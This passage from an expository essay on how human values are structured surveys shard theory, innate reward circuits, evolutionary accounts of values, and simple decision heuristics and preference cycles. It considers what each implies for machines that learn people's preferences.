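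Turner doubts that genes could produce concern for others by wiring a circuit to the place where most brains roughly locate the concept of a person. The brains of people born blind develop very differently, he argues, so in them the circuit would not connect to the concept and they would lack that concern. He allows that selection might have found another route, and at first put the chance of this below 4%. After a discussion, he raised the chance that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought to 8%, then lowered it to 3%.

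Those odds look too low. Commenters on Turner's essay described two ways genes could work without having to find a finished concept. First, animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had complex brains, so genes could attach new learning to those old signals. Second, genes could build a crude detector that matches the right concept early in life, then let learning take over. Imprinting works like this in ducklings, which follow a large moving object soon after hatching and so normally learn to recognise their mother. This second route could explain love of family more easily than it could explain a reaction to wasted money.

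In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that Turner's conclusion conflicts with the evidence on inheritance. Heritability is the share of variation among people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 and that growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Heritability also often rises with age, and for intelligence Miller gives about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He argues that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and everything else came from experience, genetic influence should fade with age. He adds that genes build spines and hearts without having to "scan" the finished organ.

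The analogy with the spine doesn't address Turner's point, because growing a spine doesn't require finding a concept that a child has yet to learn. Heritability is also a poor measure of how much genes specify. Genes build human eyes, but nearly everyone has two, so differences in the number of eyes have little to do with genes. Genes can also affect a political opinion without containing anything about politics. Turner created shard theory with Quintin Pope, and one of the theory's developers told Miller that he would expect genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. The twin studies therefore can't settle the disagreement between Miller and Turner.

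In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a possible explanation for the rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas, but nobody around her in childhood holds them. She won't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to come across arguments that appeal to her. Her genes then influence her opinions more than they did when she was ten.

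### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's own model divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts with largely random connections and acquires skills and concepts during life. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and drives and sends the learning part signals such as reward. On this view, a squirrel and a person can learn by similar methods but want different things because their steering parts reward different things.

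The steering part needs its own access to the senses, because it can't rely on concepts the animal has yet to learn. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as an approaching bird would appear to do. Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes don't point to the learned concept of death, but he thinks the innate rewards are intricate. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

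Chen and Macosko found support for this division in maps of the cells in mouse brains. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types of neuron. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more distinct types, as one would expect if each innate drive needed its own machinery. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea. A count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do, though. Chen and Macosko also took the idea from Byrnes, who helped them with the paper, so their support isn't fully independent.

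Innate rewards train a person's wants but are not the same as them, so a defender of a single utility function would have difficulty finding it in the steering part. A smoker may find nicotine rewarding and still want to quit. The defender might look there because De Font-Reaulx's formula needed some things that people value for their own sake, and innate rewards could supply them. These rewards also change with hunger and puberty, but that is a smaller difficulty because the defender can include such states in the description of the outcome. The next section describes how learning might build motives like the smoker's wish to quit out of drives.

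### Defining human values by their evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes that AI systems trying to learn human values should define those values as evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes people prefer. This is an alternative to Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It has the advantage of replacing a hypothetical process with something scientists can study, and it can explain when people's tastes will lead them astray.

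Defining human values by evolved moral intuitions doesn't yield one utility function. These intuitions clearly settle some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but give little or no guidance on others. Because they rank only some outcomes, many utility functions are consistent with them. Some of the values could also depend on context. For example, if people who grow up in a threatened society reliably come to value cohesion more, the definition would include that conditional rule.

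The difficulty comes with tastes that no longer serve people well, such as the love of sugar. An AI could respect that taste, give people the tastes they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets, or develop better weight-loss drugs. By the proposal's own account, evolutionary psychology can't determine which of these the AI should do, so the proposal falls back on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had evolved further. When people's drives conflict with their considered wishes, it therefore still needs a version of the idea it was meant to replace.

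A commenter raised a different worry, that evolution also gave people ambition and loyalty to their own tribe, and that copying these into an AI could be dangerous. The proposal's author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. That removes some of the danger, but it also leaves out much of what a preference learner would need to learn about a particular person. A learner limited to shared values might predict that Mara likes sweet things, but not whether she would rather have the doughnut or keep to her diet.

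## Shard theory: values as motives that past rewards built up

A smoker can crave cigarettes and also want to stop craving them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that both motives grew out of past rewards. In the September 2022 essay that set out shard theory, they define a value as any influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. By this definition, a liking for doughnuts and love of one's family are both values. A shard is a set of such influences that similar rewards built up.

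*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. Someone tells a joke, and the friend's smile sets off a reward in the joker's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke or to meet the friend. After many such experiences, the person has a friendship shard, a motive that these rewards built up.

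### From a reflex to a plan

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The cortex starts out largely random, as in Byrnes's model. The brain gradually builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. It also does reinforcement learning, so a reward from its innate circuits makes the thoughts that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. "Situation" here covers everything that feeds into a given circuit, including hunger and memories as well as the person's surroundings.

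Pope and Turner tell a story, which they call speculative, about how a baby comes to value juice. Suppose the genes build a circuit that issues a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. She happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice, and her brain strengthens whatever led to the sip. After some repetition she reflexively reaches for a pouch in the middle of her view, but she can't yet try to get one she can't see.

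Meanwhile, predictive learning gives her a model of the room. One day the model includes a juice pouch behind her, and she happens to turn around. Seeing the pouch triggers her old reflex to reach for it, she drinks, and the reward strengthens both the turn and the reach. Her reflexes become connected to her concepts, because she turned while she represented the juice as behind her and is now more likely to turn whenever she represents it there.

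Rewards also teach her to plan. She can already predict what her movements will do, and choosing one that she predicts will bring juice into view often leads to reward, which strengthens this way of choosing. But she now has other motives as well, and if she kept turning between the juice and a friendly adult, she would get neither, so learning favours sticking to one plan. Pope and Turner describe how she settles on a plan as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the chance of plans that her model predicts will end with her drinking juice. The shards share one model of the world, and most are about as goal-directed as a thermostat, so Pope and Turner don't think of them as little people in her head.

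Some shards in adults are sophisticated enough to respond to predictions about the person's own motives. If a smoker cares about his health and expects the craving to keep him smoking, his concern for his health will favour plans that weaken the craving, such as throwing the packet away. People who are afraid of spiders often want to lose the fear for similar reasons.

### Why people decline to stimulate their own reward circuits

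On this account, the baby learns to pursue juice rather than reward. When she drank, she was thinking about the pouch and how to reach it, so her brain strengthened those thoughts. She wasn't thinking "this will activate my sugar-reward circuit", so her brain couldn't strengthen that thought. If someone offers her, as an adult, a wire that would stimulate the circuit directly, she predicts that she would drink less juice after using it, and her juice shard makes her less likely to accept.

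*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by Turner, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. Pope and Turner think most people are not like this.

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their brains through an electrode, continuing until they were exhausted and ignoring food even when starving. This is consistent with shard theory, because by then the stimulation had strengthened lever-pressing. People who have never had such stimulation have no shard for it, and what they already care about gives them reasons to avoid it, just as many people avoid cocaine because they know they might come to want it.

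The argument is weaker for people than for simple learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes the result as a store of cached behaviours, which the agent reuses instead of calculating each time what would earn the most reward. People do sometimes make that calculation, and they can learn what reward is. *What should we think about shard theory* points out that some people seem to pursue reward, as when they seek excitement, and suggests that smarter agents may do so more. Pope and Turner accept that people can develop shards for pleasant experiences, and deny only that pleasure is all anyone values.

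### Children, shocks and sweets

The philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine a child drowning in a pond. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save the child, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. A common explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups and evolved to help their neighbours. Pope and Turner instead suppose that a simple innate circuit triggers a reward when we see a smile. On their account, we get rewards for comforting a lost child, nearly always when the child is in front of us, so our concern for children is strongest in that situation. They think this also helps to explain why people won't pay ten times as much to save ten times as many children.

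They explain obedience in a similar way. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, an authority figure told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. The share who continued to the end varied greatly with the details of the setting. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers had rewarded the volunteers for obeying, so an authority figure running an official-looking experiment activated an obedience shard that most everyday situations don't. They admit they couldn't have predicted the rate of obedience.

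The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is better support for shard theory. Someone who only weighed sweetness, health and leisure would buy the sweets or not, and would have no reason to fear the aisle. According to shard theory, she knows that seeing sweets will strengthen one of her motives, and her other motives lead her to avoid the aisle. A defender of a single utility function can reply that resisting temptation is unpleasant and she is avoiding the unpleasantness. That is a fair reply, but it requires that the sight of sweets change how she values the options.

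Shard theory explains some cases less well. Pope and Turner found an experiment on pigeons that went against their explanation of why people persist with failing projects. They don't know how the brain penalises someone for an embarrassing text message, which the genes could not have anticipated. Asked about romantic jealousy, one of them began his answer with "I don't know". A reader pointed out that rats deprived of salt are drawn to cues for extremely salty water, which an innate mechanism seems to explain better than past reward does.

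### Choosing a snack for next week

Pope and Turner also discuss the finding that people who are hungry now choose differently for a later meal. The best-known evidence comes from *Predicting Hunger*, in which Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for a snack to be delivered a week later. The researchers approached people either just after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told them at which of these times they would return. When they came back, they let everyone choose again.

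| When choosing | When eating | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Of those who chose fruit, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% |

Expecting to be hungry a week later raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 percentage points or more. Being hungry when choosing also raised it, by about 20 points, although it had no bearing on how people would feel a week later. The group that was full both times chose fruit 74% of the time, and the group that was hungry both times chose it 22% of the time, which is very close to Mara's split. Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day to vary hunger, so other differences between lunchtime and late afternoon may have contributed.

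The usual explanation is that people mispredict their future tastes. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, because someone who is full finds it as hard to imagine being hungry as to imagine another person's feelings. Pope and Turner argue instead that many adults know they will crave the chocolate bar later, but order fruit because their more deliberate motives are stronger when they are full.

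That argument has trouble explaining the choices of hungry people who picked snacks for a time when they would be full. They took more unhealthy snacks than people who were full both times, presumably not because they thought it over and decided that was best. Shard theory can still explain this if hunger strengthens cravings when people plan any meal, including next week's, but they may instead have mispredicted what they would want. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they expected to want as well as record what they chose, and this study recorded only choices.

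The second round of choices supports Pope and Turner a little more. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, and only about 5 of the others switched to fruit. Even people who were equally hungry both times switched. Read and van Leeuwen conclude that misprediction didn't cause these people to switch, because they could predict what they would want from what they already wanted. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

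But a single utility function can explain the switch if people give extra weight to the present. Suppose fruit is worth 25 now and 200 later, a chocolate bar is worth 100 now and 100 later, and people count everything after the present at half its value. At the moment of eating, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100, and they order the fruit. This model can't explain why present hunger affects next week's order, so that finding is better evidence for context-dependent motives than the switch is.

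### Is the theory testable?

One reader asked Pope and Turner for a prediction that could turn out to be false. They replied that the best way to refute the theory was to refute its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning or that evolution built most of our motives as specialised modules. They added that the theory rules out few values, because people with different reward histories should end up valuing very different things.

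This answer leaves the distinctive part of the theory untested, because many people who accept that the brain does reinforcement learning don't think that values are shards. Pope and Turner's main example of something the theory rules out has a similar problem. They say that people could not become timid around tall sunflowers, because no past reward would have made them so. But if people did, someone could probably make up childhood experiences that would explain it. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who condensed the theory into nine claims, also noted that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one.

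A good test needs a record of past rewards, made before anyone looks at the resulting values. Nobody has such a record for a human life, but engineers have one for every AI system they train. *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, promised experiments and predictions registered in advance. *Team Shard Status Report* describes a first natural experiment, in Minecraft, and concedes that it had "a couple of nasty confounds". Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material.

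Turner and his collaborators got a clearer result from a neural network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and changing different parts of the network had different effects on its behaviour. Turner takes this as evidence that the network has several goals that depend on the situation. The result shows that training on one reward can leave a system with more than one goal, and that the training record helps to predict which goals, but it doesn't show whether people work this way.

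Attempts to formalise shard theory haven't yet produced tests on people. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* treats shards as players in a game, and a commenter asked what facts about trained agents the framework predicted. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model similar to shard theory. It represents a person's state as ten numbers, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The context sets how active each value is, and the context and these activity levels together determine the probability of an action. But the model fixes the ten values in advance, whereas shard theory's central claim is that rewards create values.

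### Earlier work and what the theory leaves out

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks most of shard theory is at least approximately true but hardly any of the true parts are new. He points to earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain mainly as a prediction machine, and to models that treat the mind as many agents. He finds the new parts, including the claim about what genes can't specify, somewhat confused. He complains that the new vocabulary makes the older research harder to find, though he credits the theory with getting people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

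The lamprey example supports him, because neuroscientists had already described how regions of this fish's brain send competing bids to the striatum, such as one for fleeing and another for building a nest, and how the strongest bid wins. The reader who raised the example took it as independent confirmation of shard theory, and it may be that too. It is less fair to charge that shard theory merely repeats behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Behaviourists tied rewards to outward behaviour, while Pope and Turner think that what a reward strengthens depends on what the person was thinking.

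A cognitive science graduate who reviewed the theory for a BlueDot course on AI safety raised a more serious objection, that learning from reward is only one of several ways people learn. Much of what guides their long-term plans comes from what other people tell them or do. They can also direct their attention deliberately. Someone who reaches for a colleague's juice may stop because he remembers whose lunch it is. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their essay skips imitation, culture and moral philosophy. These are large omissions from an account of human values, and *What should we think about shard theory* concludes that the theory describes animals better than adult humans.

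Pope and Turner do give planning a role, and Chan inferred that the motives that plan ahead should take control over time. If Mara's concern for her health leads her to walk home by a route without a bakery, her doughnut shard is rarely active and gets no further rewards, so it weakens. The BlueDot review replies that if planning motives reliably won, nobody would struggle with a diet. Another critic objects that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but says little about how reflexes become such shards. Turner agreed that this gap was substantial.

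Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, argues that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how a person resolves conflicts between motives. Someone may be unable to kill many people face to face but able to drop a bomb on them. If he notices this, he could decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The stronger motive may not prevail, since a person who enjoys mocking his opponents may come to endorse his faint unease about it. Turner replied that a motive's strength still matters, and that a motive is most likely to disappear when other motives that influence reflection oppose it. Both views are compatible with shard theory, which doesn't yet predict which motives will survive.

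### Reward circuits, shards and utility functions

A single utility function can often imitate a set of shards. In Chan's toy model, each shard produces a number, and the person follows one shard or another by the Boltzmann rule, with these numbers in place of utilities. Suppose Mara's health shard always produces 1.1, while her doughnut shard produces 0 when she is full and 2.2 when she is hungry. She then chooses fruit 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the time when full and 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25% of the time when hungry, which is what she does. Nobody could tell from these choices whether she has two shards or one utility function that takes hunger into account.

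*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about context in general. It argues that bodily drives are hard to reduce to a single reward because they are constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. An animal needs to keep its temperature, salt and acidity each within limits, and extra warmth doesn't make up for a lack of salt.

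Shard theory can add a limit on which contexts should count. A shard theorist would expect a blue plate to affect Mara's choice only if blue plates had featured in her past rewards, perhaps because her grandmother always served doughnuts on them. Researchers could test this by serving some people treats on blue plates for a few months and seeing whether the colour later affected their choices.

The reward circuitry and the shards are different things, and neither is a utility function. The shards push for or against particular plans, more strongly in some situations than others. A preference learner that could read Mara's reward circuitry perfectly might recommend the wire, which she would refuse. One that watched her choices only after lunch would learn about the motives active when she is full, and might fail to predict what she ate at five o'clock.

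Turner doesn't rule out that a person could end up with a utility function. In 2022 he guessed that one would emerge on reflection, as a settlement among the shards that the person endorses.

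## Simple decision rules fitted to their environments

Shard theory offers an account of where a person's motives come from, but it explains less well how she chooses when they conflict. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd think people often choose using heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, rather than weighing considerations against one another. On this view, each person has a toolbox of such rules, and a rule is ecologically rational if it fits the environment where she uses it.

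*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a much easier way for a fielder to catch a ball than calculating where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Once the ball is high in the air, she keeps her eyes on it and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. This brings her to the place where the ball comes down.

The programme builds on Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, point out that Simon disagreed with the view, held by some decision scientists, that people obviously maximise some function and the only question is which one. He argued that to maximise anything, people would have to list every possible outcome, rank them all and give each a probability,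 which they usually can't do in real life.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, also object to the idea of a common currency in the brain. Some things, such as friendship or honour, may not convert into any shared unit, and someone making a choice that involves them may do best to base the decision on one good reason. Some moral rules, covered in a later section, may work similarly.

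### Take-the-best

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more people. She knows a few facts about each, such as whether it is the capital and whether it has a football team in the top league. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such facts cues. A cue's validity is the share of pairs for which it picks the right city, out of the pairs where the two cities differ on it. If there are 100 pairs where only one city has a team, and that city is larger in 87 of them, the cue's validity is 0.87.

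Someone using take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. She chooses the city that cue favours. If neither city is the capital but one has a team, she picks the one with the team, even if every remaining cue favours the other.

Take-the-best does surprisingly well against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. Across 20 sets of real data, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while regression used all the available cues, an average of 7.7. Regression fitted the data it had already seen more closely, but on new data take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

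The explanation lies in two kinds of error. A method has high bias if it would be wrong even on average over many samples of data, because it is too rigid to match the true pattern. It has high variance if its answers change a lot from one sample to the next, because it is flexible enough to fit accidents. Statisticians write

total error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is whatever no method could predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 days of London temperatures. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted those 30 days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best, and more flexible ones did worse. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. There a degree-2 curve, which can't match the truth, predicted better than a degree-10 curve, which can.

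Take-the-best benefits in the same way, because it ignores how the cues relate to one another and so has fewer chance patterns to fit. But its advantage depends on the environment. In one artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, it did worse than a version that took those relations into account. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, also finds the heuristic's wins less surprising than Gigerenzer makes them sound, since one of the contests compared it with a regression that had 18 variables and only twenty-odd observations.

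These contests are about facts, though, such as a city's population, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. Mara's choice between fruit and a doughnut has no such external standard. The results show that simple rules can help people judge which flat will be noisy or which food will fill them up, but they don't show that people lack a stable view about noise or fullness.

### The priority heuristic

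Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 as an account of preferences between gambles. *Beyond the Surface* sets out its three steps for choices between two gambles:

1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by more than 10% of the largest payoff on offer, take the gamble with the better worst payoff.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst payoff. If they differ by more than 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
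3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the better best payoff.

These steps reproduce Allais's choices, which no utility function for money allows. In the first choice, the worst payoffs are $2,400 for the safe option and $0 for the gamble, a difference of far more than $250, so a person following the heuristic takes the safe option. In the second, the worst payoff of both gambles is $0, and their chances of paying it, 66% and 67%, are too close to decide the choice. She therefore compares the best payoffs and takes the gamble with $2,500. Neither choice requires her to assign a value to any amount of money or multiply anything by a probability.

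The same steps give absurd results elsewhere. Offered $101 for certain or a 90% chance of $1,000, someone following them would take the $101, because the worst payoffs differ by just over $100. If the safe payment fell to $99, she would switch to the gamble. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013) accepts that people make trade-offs when a choice is easy, as this one is, but argues that they may do so by simple rules too. People who chose the gamble with the higher average payoff rarely said they had calculated it, and instead gave reasons such as "$900 is a lot more than $125". *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* adds that earlier work defined the "minimum" and "maximum" outcomes only in words, with no general definition for gambles that mix gains and losses.

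### Three flats and no utility function

Heuristics are a problem for any machine that infers what people want by assuming that they pursue a reward. Suppose Ines compares flats two at a time. If the prices differ by more than 1, she takes the cheaper flat, and otherwise she takes the better one.

| Flat | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A and B differ in price by only 1, so she takes B. For the same reason she takes C over B. But A and C differ by 2, so she takes A over C. A utility function would have to rank B above A, C above B and A above C, which is impossible.

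Suppose a learner that uses the Boltzmann rule sees Ines make each of these choices ten times. The rule depends only on differences in utility, and the three differences around the loop must add up to zero. To give one of her choices a higher probability, the learner has to give another a lower one, and the best fit sets all three differences to zero. The learner concludes that Ines doesn't care which flat she gets and gives every choice a 50% chance, although she is completely predictable.

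A learner that sees only two of the pairs does worse because it finds no contradiction, and the flat it recommends depends on which pair it missed. If it has seen her choose between A and B and between B and C, it will rank C first and confidently predict that she will take C over A. If it has seen A against C and B against C, it will rank A first. If it has seen A against B and A against C, it will rank B first.

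In theory a trader could drain money from Ines, but Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, note a lack of evidence that people's actual inconsistencies leave them worse off. A defender of utility functions could treat flat A as a different outcome whenever the alternative changes, but then, as with the relabelled bread and fruit, the function would no longer help to predict Ines's next choice.

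*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) describes a person who chooses between two options by finding the attribute on which they differ most and taking the option that is better on it. She computes no utilities, but under many conditions she makes the same choices as someone who does. A learner that fits a utility function to her choices could therefore predict them well and still be wrong about how she decides.

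### Do people choose in circles?

In 1969, Amos Tversky looked for cycles like Ines's using five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chances, so a person might choose the one with the larger prize. But the chances of the first and last gambles differed obviously, so she might choose the one more likely to win. Tversky tested eight people, selected from eighteen because they leaned this way in a preliminary session, and most of them made cyclic choices.

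Preference cycles rule out a utility function. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* (2025) argues that theorists seem to have required transitivity because it suited the mathematics, and that empirical studies came much later.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). People rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers had looked for cycles in what each person chose most often. But someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can produce such a cycle if her ranking changes. Suppose Ines's neighbour ranks the flats C, B, A on a third of days, B, A, C on another third and A, C, B on the rest. He takes B over A, C over B and A over C, each two thirds of the time.

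A stricter test can tell the two of them apart. If a person always has some transitive ranking in mind, the chance that she takes B over A, plus the chance that she takes C over B, minus the chance that she takes C over A, can't be more than 1. The neighbour passes with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and Ines fails with 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found many of them consistent with transitive preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, used this criterion and an older one to reclassify the participants in a brain-imaging study. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) also treats violations as fairly scarce, but recommends that researchers report how many they find.

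So most people probably don't choose like Ines, at least not in laboratories. This is weaker evidence for a single utility function than it might seem. The neighbour has a consistent ranking on any given day, but no single ranking describes him over a month, and a learner that pooled his choices would infer that he is as indifferent as Ines. Transitive choice is compatible with everything that shard theorists or drive theorists believe about Mara.

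### Testing the toolbox

A theory that lets people use many rules can explain almost anything, since a researcher can add another rule whenever a choice doesn't fit. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers addressed this problem in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (2013) with Bayesian model comparison, which judges a theory by how probable the data were under it before they were observed. A theory that could have fitted many different sets of choices spreads its probability over all of them, so it scores lower than a less flexible theory that fits the observed choices equally well.

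Suppose someone makes ten choices on which two rules disagree. One theory is that she always uses rule 1 but slips 10% of the time. The toolbox theory is that she uses rule 1 for some fraction of her choices and rule 2 for the rest, with every fraction equally likely beforehand. If she follows rule 1 all ten times, that record had a 35% chance under the single-rule theory and a 9% chance under the toolbox theory, so the data favour the single rule by about four to one. If she follows each rule five times, the data favour the toolbox by about 60 to one. Scheibehenne and his colleagues showed that comparing theories this way could limit the number of rules in a toolbox and test toolboxes against rival theories in several areas of psychology.

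The largest test of theories of risky choice supports a role for context, though not quite the one that Gigerenzer and Todd describe. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, while the largest earlier collection had fewer than 300. They trained neural networks, each limited to the form of one kind of theory, and tested them on about 1,000 pairs not used in training.

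| Theory | What the network could learn | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also any distortion of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles together | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities | 84.2% |

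Predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. A utility function can't capture this dependence, because it gives each gamble a value regardless of what else is on offer. The mixture of theories predicted about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other weighs losses more heavily. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied best predicted which function applied.

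In this sense the best model of people's choices varies with the problem. But each part of the mixture still multiplies values by weights and adds them up, which a fast heuristic is supposed to avoid. A single utility function for money also gets 81% of the pairs right. The figures in the table describe what most people chose. The mixture also predicted individuals' choices slightly better than the best standard version of prospect theory, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

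Peterson and colleagues also found that theories written by psychologists and economists did better than flexible networks when data were scarce, but worse when data were plentiful. The trade-off between bias and variance therefore applies to scientists' models of people too. A preference learner with a few dozen observations of one person may do better by assuming a simple theory, even one known to be slightly wrong.

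### Choosing which rule to use

A theory with several rules has to explain when people use each one. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, complain that decades of research on heuristics left engineers with a long list of shortcuts and little idea which one would apply in a new setting.

One answer is that people learn it. In a theory that Rieskamp and Philipp Otto published in 2006, a person keeps a score for each rule, adds whatever she earns by using it, and uses each rule in proportion to its score. If two rules start at 10 and then earn her 30 and 10, their scores are 40 and 20, and she uses the better one two thirds of the time. This explains how rules come to fit their environments. But the theory needs something that counts as earnings, so it still includes an objective, which now guides the choice of rules. Ines's rule for flats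 may contain no utility function, but if she keeps it because she has liked the flats it led her to, a learner might reasonably try to infer what she liked about them.

Resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of limited time and computing power, makes this objective explicit. A person uses the procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and effort it takes. Suppose that weighing everything finds the best flat 90% of the time and takes effort worth 2, while a quick rule finds it 80% of the time and takes effort worth 0.5. If the best flat is worth 10 more than the others, weighing everything gives 9 − 2 = 7 and the quick rule gives 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so she should use the quick rule. If the best flat is worth 100 more, the results are 88 and 79.5, so she should weigh everything. Ho and Griffiths hope that resource rationality will combine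 the breadth of expected utility theory with a realistic picture of human limits.

Todd and Gigerenzer reject this approach, which they call optimisation under constraints, because working out the best moment to stop thinking can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. That is a good objection to the idea that people do this calculation in their heads, but learning or natural selection could favour good rules without anyone doing it.

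Critics' deeper complaint is that nobody could refute the theory. If Ines thinks for less time than the calculated optimum, a researcher can conclude that she finds thinking more burdensome than he assumed. If she thinks for longer, he can suggest that she enjoys comparing flats. With enough freedom to choose her utilities, her limits and the burden of thinking, he can make any behaviour optimal, just as anyone who can redescribe the options freely can make any choice consistent. Pothos and Pleskac recount that utility theory once got stuck over what people were supposed to maximise, which invited explanations after the fact, until von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied conditions that researchers could state in advance.

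The complaint is right about any study that sets the costs to fit the behaviour it is explaining, but not if the researcher measures the costs separately. The researcher could use one task to estimate what a minute of thought costs Ines, then predict how long she will spend on another. In the example above, raising the stakes from 10 to 100 should make her stop using the quick rule. If she kept using it, the theory with those costs would be wrong.

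### Working back from choices to rules

If a learner knows roughly how someone decides, it can sometimes recover what she wants even from her mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people animations of a character collecting a gem in a maze, where some gems lay behind locked doors and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and then gets stuck at the second. Viewers guessed that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. At the same moment, a model based on the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that the character has planned the whole route, shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach. A model in which the character plans only a few steps ahead agreed with the viewers, and its guesses correlated at 0.87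 with theirs across all 16 animations. But the researchers had given the model the possible goals and the kind of planner to expect, which a learner watching a real person has to find out.

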